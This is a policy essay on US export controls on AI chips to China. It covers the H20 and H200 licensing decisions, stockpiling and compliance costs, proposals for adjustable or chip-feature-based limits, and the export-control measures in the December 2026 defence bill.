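On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had designed the chip for that market, so few other customers wanted it, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

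The administration reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Some officials argued that the ban was handing the Chinese market to Huawei. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described the H20 as a negotiating chip in the trade talks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked its release to the magnets. Huawei's chips were improving but had not changed much since April, so the reversal looks mostly like part of a trade deal.

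In August BIS began issuing licences, and the government expected 15 percent of the proceeds from licensed sales. The payment was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment.

Beijing then discouraged the purchases that Washington had just allowed. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and officials urged Chinese firms to avoid the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. At 15 percent, the US government's share would have been at most $7.5 million.

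### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that meet several conditions:

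- **Performance:** The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000.
- **Memory:** The chip exchanges less than 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with its working memory.
- **Volume:** Exports of the product to China, measured in TPP, come to no more than half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. They must not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American users.
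- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory checks a sample from every shipment, in the United States.
- **Buyers:** The chips are not for military users, and the buyer screens anyone who will use them remotely.

The H200 has a TPP of 15,824 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS named, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s. BIS therefore set both limits just above an existing chip so that it could license it, whereas it had set the 2022 limits low enough to restrict the A100. The memory condition also fixes a weakness in the earlier tests, which did not cover the H20's fast memory.

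The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This makes it hard for a company to design a new chip for China just below the limits. Because the volume condition sets the quota at half of American sales, a chip sold only in China would seem to have a quota of zero.

The H200 quota is large. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (Tang and Tran, 2026), cites an estimate of just under 1 million chips. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so that many chips would slightly exceed Huawei's entire output for 2026, which Epoch AI estimates at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s.

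The new policy covers only exports from the United States, although TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. BIS still presumes that it will deny a licence for shipments from other countries, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The chips therefore have to go to an American laboratory first. A proclamation of 14 January put a 25 percent duty on their import, so the government could collect its share without taxing an export.

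### How many chips reached China

Washington approved the export of far more chips to China than Beijing let in. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence records that cover both Nvidia and AMD. The other figures below come from Reuters' sources and cover only Nvidia's H200.

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Companies sought licences for | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | 879,868 |
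| In Hong Kong awaiting shipment, early November | about 600,000 |
| Obtained by several large Chinese internet companies | about 10,000 each |

BIS thus approved about 26 percent of what companies asked for. Its approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Both companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and are marked "Approved, not shipped" in the records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

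David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said even before the January rule that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Deliveries were still negligible in mid-July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). That month Chinese officials reportedly told some companies they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total. The officials wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese chips.

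ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August. Each company's American licences reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* that Hong Kong, where the chips were waiting, lacked the power to run them.

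Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 percent of its data-centre revenue. At $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, which is hard to reconcile with a reported stock of 600,000 in Hong Kong, worth $18 billion at the same price. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the reported stock may be too large.

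On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before amid allegations about his personal conduct. CBS News's *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* links those allegations to greater scrutiny of the company's Chinese business.

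In early December 2026, American policy still allowed licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, but Nvidia was not shipping them and Beijing had not approved large imports. Party leaders in Congress had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, one of which would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A ban written into law would make it harder for a president to allow those sales as a concession in negotiations.

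### Was the H200 decision an adjustment?

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the January rule by arguing that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". He added that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). President Trump stressed benefits to American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers (reported by the law firm ArentFox Schiff in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).

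The H200 decision seems to have been partly an adjustment to changed technology and partly a bargain. Nvidia's best customers had moved on to Blackwell chips, and several of the conditions address security risks. But the published rule contains no estimate of what Chinese factories could supply or what China's armed forces could do with an H200. GAO found much the same gap when the government raised the computer limit in 2002. The decision also followed a summit with President Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, and the 25 percent duty does nothing for security.

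Tang and Tran object that the policy leaves unclear whether the controls are meant to cap China's capabilities, slow their growth or merely influence how they develop. They think the policy helps Chinese developers train models now but will not keep them dependent on American chips, because Beijing decides how many to let in. Chinese officials have reportedly made some imports conditional on purchases of Chinese chips, using a "70:30" ratio. American officials would also struggle to check who uses the chips once they are in China.

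Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and argues that partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan cannot plan around it. The H200 decision also weakens Washington's case to those partners. Washington has asked Dutch and Japanese toolmakers to give up sales to China for security reasons, and they can now point to an American company that is allowed to sell restricted chips there if the government gets a share of the proceeds.

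A bargain can still be worthwhile if the concession is worth more than the security lost. The H200 is a weak example of this because Beijing hardly used what Washington offered. Controls used for bargaining also need to be easy to lift, but companies deciding whether to invest in compliance and governments deciding whether to match the controls want to know that they will last.

### Buying ahead of a control

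When buyers expect a control, they purchase early. Suppose a Chinese factory will need a $100 million machine in two years. Buying it now adds $20 million in interest and storage, but the factory would lose $200 million in profit if a ban left it without the machine. If *p* is the probability of a ban, buying early pays when

p × 200 > 20, or p > 10 percent

A credible rumour may be enough, and each new round of controls makes the next rumour more credible.

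The controls of December 2024 show how much buyers can purchase in advance. Welch and Schneider (2024), in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, interviewed two analysts, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis and Gregory Allen of CSIS, on the day BIS released the controls. Patel said that China's share of the large toolmakers' sales had risen from about 30 percent to the high 40s after October 2022, peaking at 49 percent at some companies. Allen said that Chinese buyers had bought three to five years' worth of equipment and were struggling to install it as fast as it arrived. China's share rose partly because memory makers outside China cut their spending in 2023.

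Chinese companies also bought high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before a new restriction took effect. They accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM sales, and BIS gave them roughly another month to buy. Patel saw a reason for the delay in Samsung's stock of older memory that Nvidia no longer wanted. But Chinese companies had stockpiled 10 million stacks, enough for about 1.25 million Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each. Huawei was still using that stockpile in 2026, so the control took well over a year to have much of its intended effect.

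Slow and widely expected changes probably cause more stockpiling than frequent ones. Allen attributes the yearly timing of the Biden rules to long negotiations among American departments, companies and allied governments, which gave Chinese buyers time to look for loopholes and place orders. BIS can shorten this period by issuing rules without notice, as it did in January 2026, but exporters then have less time to prepare and no chance to point out mistakes.

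Loosening controls can also cause a rush to buy if buyers doubt that it will last. Such doubt may partly explain why companies sought licences for 3.4 million chips. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no licence, at a list price of over $35 billion. Strong demand for AI could explain both figures, and there is no good way to separate its effect from that of fear of the next control.

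### Compliance, investment and trust

Each change also creates work for companies. An application under the January rule needs nine certifications, including supply data, a description of the buyer's security and a list of certain remote users. ArentFox Schiff warns that exporters take on risk by certifying such facts, many of which only the Chinese buyer can know. BIS expected 100 more applications a year and estimated that they would take 28.3 extra hours in total, or about 17 minutes each. That estimate can hardly include the time needed to gather the evidence.

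Companies also have to work out which rules apply after a change is announced but before the legal text is published. Nvidia waited more than five weeks after the President's announcement for the H200 conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for 18 months after the administration said it would not enforce it. During such a gap, a cautious company stops selling, while a bolder one keeps selling and takes a legal risk.

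Uncertainty is expensive in this industry because companies commit money long before they deliver. Nvidia has to reserve foundry and packaging capacity months before it can ship an H200. After the H20 write-off, it has good reason to reserve less for China or charge more for the risk. The bank Jefferies estimated that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kress said orders for newer chips would make up for the loss, but a supplier without such a backlog could not be so confident.

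Foreign buyers may respond to repeated changes by depending less on American suppliers. Chatham House links the growth of "sovereign AI" projects, in which governments build their own computing and models, to American unpredictability. Governments also pursue these projects for other reasons, such as local jobs and control over data, so it is unclear how much business American companies have lost because of unpredictability. The evidence is more direct for chipmaking tools, where competitors have cited the risk of future American rules to win sales.

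#### The staff behind the rules

BIS has to write every revision, explain it to exporters and review the resulting applications. Triolo, writing in The Wire China in spring 2025, counted more than 800 pages of rules from the Biden administration and said that only a handful of officials understood them. The Commerce Department's new leadership had dismissed two of those officials that February, which he said stunned allies, including Japan. Triolo works for a firm that advises technology companies, and he argues for fewer controls, but the loss of expertise matters just as much to someone who wants stricter ones.

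Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of licence applications had stalled at BIS. Case-by-case review is more work for an agency than a simple ban, because reviewers have to judge each buyer and later check whether it kept its promises. The Commerce Department had the same problem with its inspections of exported computers. If BIS lacks the staff for this work, licence conditions may go unenforced, and applications that nobody processes may in effect be refused.

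### Does unpredictability deter evasion?

A company may be less willing to design a chip just below a limit if it fears that officials will soon move the limit. Gina Raimondo was trying to create this fear in 2023 when she promised to control such a chip "the very next day". The H20 write-off showed that a rule change could cause real losses. Uncertainty should also discourage operators from building data centres that depend on a legal gap, since BIS may close it before they recover their investment.

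But the deterrent seems to have been weak. Nvidia still offers a graphics card that complies with the limits, and its Chinese customers have ordered millions. Smuggling continued through every policy change. By late October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The higher price makes evasion more expensive for buyers, but it also makes smuggling more profitable.

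The effect of uncertainty also depends on which way a company expects the rules to change. Fear of a tighter rule can discourage it from exploiting a gap, but hope of a looser one gives it a reason to keep lobbying and keep a product ready. After the reversals of 2025, a chipmaker could reasonably expect a change in either direction.

The other reply to complaints about change is that a stable rule can be worse. If BIS had left the October 2022 test alone, Nvidia could have kept selling its fastest processors to China with slower links. The opinion exempting cloud computing did not change from 2009 to 2026, which let Chinese developers train models on rented chips. In these cases the old rule no longer worked, and changing it did more than move costs from one year to the next. The H20 decisions are harder to defend this way, because by August 2025 BIS was licensing the same chip that Nvidia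 had written off in the spring.

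## How could adjustment be built into the rules?

BIS reversed its position on the H20 within months, partly as a trade concession, yet it left its opinion on cloud computing unchanged for 17 years. Rules for changing controls could guard against both abrupt reversals and long inaction. They would have to specify what triggers a change, who decides, how quickly, and what happens if nobody acts.

### What BIS can already do

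BIS can act quickly by issuing an interim final rule and taking comments later, or by telling a single company that a product now needs a licence. An exporter unsure how a rule applies can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

But none of these tools makes BIS reconsider an old limit. BIS has no fixed deadline for answering comments on an interim rule, and it took almost two years to answer those on its 2022 standards rule. An advisory opinion explains the existing rule but cannot change a threshold. The 2018 Act calls for continuing evaluation but sets no date for it and no penalty for skipping it. An old limit therefore stays in force until BIS acts, even if it no longer works.

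The table compares six ways to change that.

| Design | What triggers a change | Who decides | How fast | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit tied to the rival's best chip | A better Chinese chip reaches volume production | Officials who estimate Chinese output | As often as they publish an estimate | The limit falls behind Chinese chips |
| Limit tied to the frontier | An American company sells a faster chip | Nobody, if a formula sets the limit | At once | The limit rises anyway |
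| Scheduled review or expiry | A date | BIS, perhaps with outside experts | Every year or two | The limit stays, or lapses if it has an expiry date |
| Volume cap | A new count of sales or output | BIS | Usually once a year | The old cap stays |
| Exports conditional on chip features | A company adds a security feature | BIS certifies the chip | Months for simple features, years for others | Chips without the feature stay restricted |
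| Short list agreed with allies | Governments reach agreement | Every participating government | Months to years | Each country keeps its own rules |

### Match the rival or follow the frontier?

In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, proposed a "rolling technical threshold". It would let American companies sell China chips that are at most slightly better than the best ones China makes in volume. This resembles the lower bound that Goodman and colleagues used for computers in the 1990s.

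Tying the limit to the frontier is an older idea. Jake Sullivan rejected this "sliding scale" in 2022, and Howard Lutnick used similar reasoning in 2025 when he defended sales of the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 56,000 and Huawei's Ascend 950DT about 8,000. Suppose one rule sets the limit at the Chinese chip's performance and the other at a quarter of the American chip's. The table shows what each rule would permit now and after one more chip generation, assuming performance doubles.

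| Situation | Best American chip | Best Chinese chip | Limit matched to the Chinese chip | Limit at a quarter of the American chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 56,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 14,000 |
| Both double | 112,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 28,000 |
| Only the American chip doubles | 112,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 28,000 |
| Only the Chinese chip doubles | 56,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 14,000 |

Today both designs would block the H200, which has a TPP of 15,824. After both chips double, both designs would allow it.

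The frontier limit does not depend on what China can make. If only the American chip improves, the limit doubles although Chinese factories have gained nothing. When the Chinese chip alone improves, the limit blocks American chips weaker than those Huawei already sells. The limit also depends on how officials measure the frontier. At 8 bits the B300's TPP is 36,000, so a limit of a quarter of that would be only 9,000.

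Matching the rival avoids these problems, but officials then have to decide which chips the rival can make on its own. The older Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, more than the 950DT, but it relies on foreign memory and many units contain TSMC dies. If officials counted it as Chinese, the limit would rise by half because of parts that Huawei stockpiled or obtained despite the controls.

A more serious weakness is that a performance match ignores quantity. On Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei will make about 240,000 of its 950DT chips with Chinese memory in 2026, equal to about 120,000 H100s. Companies have sought licences to sell 3.4 million chips to China. If they sold that many chips with a TPP of 8,000, the total would be

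3,400,000 × 8,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1.7 million H100-equivalents

That is about 14 times Huawei's capacity to make the matching chip with Chinese memory, and almost twice its total output of AI chips this year. No American chip sold would be better than the best Chinese one, but Chinese developers would have far more computing power.

### Review dates and expiry

Gupta and Reddie (2023) propose in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* that the Commerce Department update its performance limits every two years and reconsider its choice of metrics every five. Experts from universities and industry would advise on both. A standing technical committee would also help BIS judge companies that apply for licences.

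The separate review of measurements is useful because a new kind of chip can make a measure irrelevant. For example, Cerebras's WSE-2 fills a whole silicon wafer and has 123 times as many cores as Nvidia's A100. A job that fits on one WSE-2 hardly needs the fast chip-to-chip links that BIS was measuring in 2022.

Two years is a long time between updates, though. At the growth rate the MIT group measured, the best chip becomes about 2.6 times as fast in that time. Gupta and Reddie write in the same article that controls should evolve yearly. Buyers could also stockpile ahead of a published date, and BIS could miss the deadline.

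An expiry date would force officials to decide whether to renew a control, which would otherwise lapse. But an overworked agency could then let a control lapse by accident, and a president could let one lapse as a concession without having to defend the choice. The suspended Affiliates Rule has the opposite default, because its restrictions return on 10 January 2027 unless BIS extends the pause.

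### Caps on quantity

A volume cap directly addresses the weakness of a performance match. BIS's January 2026 rule already includes one, limiting a chip's exports to China to half of its American sales. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026) estimates the cap at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what forecasters then expected Chinese factories to produce this year. Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's production alone is about as large as the cap.

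Tying the cap to American sales protects American buyers, but it lets China buy more whenever the American market grows. Officials could instead tie the cap to Chinese production. A cap of 25 percent of Huawei's output of 880,000 H100-equivalents would be 220,000. This would keep imports small relative to what China can make, but it requires a good estimate of Chinese output. Forecasts for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 800,000 chips, so a 25 percent cap could have been between 50,000 and 200,000.

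McGuire, as Khawam reports, thinks the January rule shows that no policy of selling AI chips to China can be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security". A cap limits how many chips are sold but not who uses them, and buyers can move them once they are in China. This objection is strong if the aim is to keep every chip from the Chinese military, but weaker if the aim is to limit China's total computing power, because then the number of chips matters more than who has them.

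### Exports that depend on the chip's features

In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposed a rule that would give chipmakers a reason to build chips that officials can track. In countries with a high risk of smuggling, the cap on licence-free imports would fall from the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year per company to 200. Chips with approved security features would keep the higher cap. A smuggler who wanted 50,000 chips without those features would then need 250 shell companies instead of 30.

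The simplest feature is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Shanghai is roughly 3,700 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip in Shanghai would take at least 25 milliseconds, while a chip in the same city as the server could answer in a few. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. He could still try to copy the chip's secret key to a device near the server, so the chip has to protect that key.

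The check locates a chip only to within tens or hundreds of miles, which may not be precise enough to distinguish northern Vietnam from southern China. A smuggler can also take the chip offline. Burga replies that losing contact with the chip would alert BIS, which could then concentrate its inspections on missing chips.

Under his draft rule, chips could qualify through location checks starting 60 days after publication. Chips that slow down when someone moves or misuses them could qualify after ten months, though he accepts that some of these features need years of research. Chipmakers would have to prove that a feature works, and BIS could withdraw approval if someone defeated it. If a company never applied, its chips would stay under the lower cap, so a delay at BIS would not loosen the control.

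BIS did something similar in 2016, when it exempted sensitive data from ordinary export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a strict standard. Burga notes that all the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard.

The licence exception that Burga wanted to amend was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since rescinded. But BIS could apply the same idea to the licence requirements it introduced in November 2026, for example by exempting chips with location checks. Burga's list of risky destinations included Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, four of the five countries that BIS chose.

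However, location checks show only where a chip is, not who is using it, so they would catch a chip smuggled to Shanghai but not one in Malaysia that a Shanghai company rents. Burga also opposes relying on such features for sales to China itself, because a government has the means to defeat them.

Although the law doesn't require it, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would make foreign companies that rent out its chips adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American audits, according to Faisal. Owners can probably tamper with software more easily than with a feature built into the chip.

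### A shorter list agreed with allies

The bargain that Whitney and colleagues proposed for chipmaking tools would produce a shorter list that allies also enforce. It would restrict less trade and leave buyers with fewer alternative suppliers.

Agreement takes time, though, and the least willing government can delay a change. Japan and the Netherlands took most of a year to match the American tool rules of 2022, and some allies lack the legal powers to copy every American control. The design therefore suits tools, where the leading suppliers are in several countries and the technology changes fairly slowly. It is less useful for AI chips, because American companies design most of the ones Washington wants to restrict and performance can double before governments agree.

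### The bills before Congress

On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes three chip measures and that the House could vote on it within days. The measures are not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

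| Measure | What Congress would fix in law | What it would leave to the Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | An 18-month ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China, and 30 days for Congress to block licences for other advanced chips | Which of those other licences to propose |
| Chip Security Act | A duty to track advanced AI chips sent abroad | Whether to use location tracking or inventory monitoring |
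| MATCH Act | A ban on using American technology in exports of several advanced tools to China, and 150 days for allies to align their rules | Permission to service restricted tools in China |

The package would also require licences for remote access to AI chips, a requirement BIS already introduced in November. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act, an earlier version of which would have banned servicing outright. The Act still sets a deadline for talks with allies and a consequence for missing it, both of which such talks usually lack.

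#### Limits written into the law

The AI OVERWATCH Act goes furthest in taking decisions away from BIS. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one version by 42 votes to 2 in January. In April, Republican Jim Banks, Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four other senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). The Senate version shows how a statute can set technical limits.

The bill copied the performance limits BIS set in October 2023 and added limits on memory and interconnect bandwidth. Any data-centre chip above one of these limits would need an individual licence to go to China. The H20 would need one because its memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes per second, above the bill's limit of 1,400. BIS would have to refuse every licence for a chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more.

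The bill also tried to stop companies from designing chips to fall just under the ban. A chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 would face automatic refusal at a TPP of only 4,800, or at a lower TPP if its density was high enough. A new chip with the H20's computing power and density would still escape automatic refusal, though it would need a licence because of its fast memory. Oddly, the rule would let BIS license an old H200 with a TPP of 15,824 but not a new chip with a third of its computing power.

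BIS could not change these numbers until two years after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. Even then, a committee of several departments would have to approve the change by majority vote, and the change could not harm national security. BIS would also have to refuse all licences for covered chips until two weeks after Congress received the strategy, so the refusals would continue indefinitely if the department never finished it.

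The strategy could at least supply evidence that earlier decisions lacked. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* requires it to include a count of China's AI chip production and an assessment of whether China would reduce its own efforts if it could buy American chips. Officials need this information to match a limit to foreign supply.

A two-year lock is risky because Chinese chips may improve faster than the law lets the limits change. If the department had delivered the strategy in March 2027, BIS could not have moved the limits before March 2029. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in late 2028, with a TPP of about 32,000. If it succeeds, the law would forbid sales of American chips weaker than Huawei's best, although Huawei might still be able to make only a small number of Ascend 970s.

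The version that Banks secured in the Senate's defence bill in July limited the ban to 18 months, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The December text has the same limit. If the President signs it this month, the ban would end around June 2028, before the Ascend 970 is due.

### Binding officials or leaving them free

The best reason to put a limit in statute is to keep officials from trading it away in negotiations with Beijing, as they did with the 2025 control on chip-design software. If the president cannot lift a ban, Beijing has less reason to withhold rare earth magnets to get it lifted. Allied governments may also be more willing to match a control they expect to last.

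The same commitment is a disadvantage when the facts change or a bargain would be worthwhile. Most commercial satellites stayed on the weapons list for 15 years after Congress put them there. Agencies that want to correct a mistaken number can do so much sooner.

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, agreed with a critic who called the January version of the AI OVERWATCH Act an assault on the president's authority. Khawam answers that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that presidents control exports only because Congress has delegated that power to them. Congress can therefore take some of it back, but may not choose good limits.

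Giving Congress time to object is a milder restraint. The January version borrowed this from the law on arms sales, under which members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block a sale. None has succeeded, mainly because Congress would need enough votes to override a veto. The process restrains sales mostly through delay and publicity. The State Department shows committees its plans several weeks before the formal notice, and a senior member can usually hold up a sale until the department answers objections. A similar process for chips would slow a deal like the one over the H200 and make officials explain it, but it probably wouldn't stop a determined president.

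A law could also make controls easy to tighten and hard to loosen. The April bill did this in part, because any chip that BIS added to entry 3A090 would automatically need a licence under the statute, while BIS could not remove a chip that exceeded the statute's limits. Such a law would let BIS respond quickly to a new loophole and would make controls less useful as concessions in negotiations. But controls would tend to accumulate, even after they stopped serving a purpose, unless each had an expiry date.

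Some restraints set a test that officials can hardly apply honestly. Before approving a licence under the April bill, BIS would have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support Chinese military or surveillance capabilities, even indirectly. No official could know that about a company as large as Alibaba, so careful officials would refuse every application and compliant ones would sign without knowing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the chip curbs in November, "We just need them enforced" (Stanciuc 2026, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*). BIS would need inspectors and licensing staff to enforce any of these designs.
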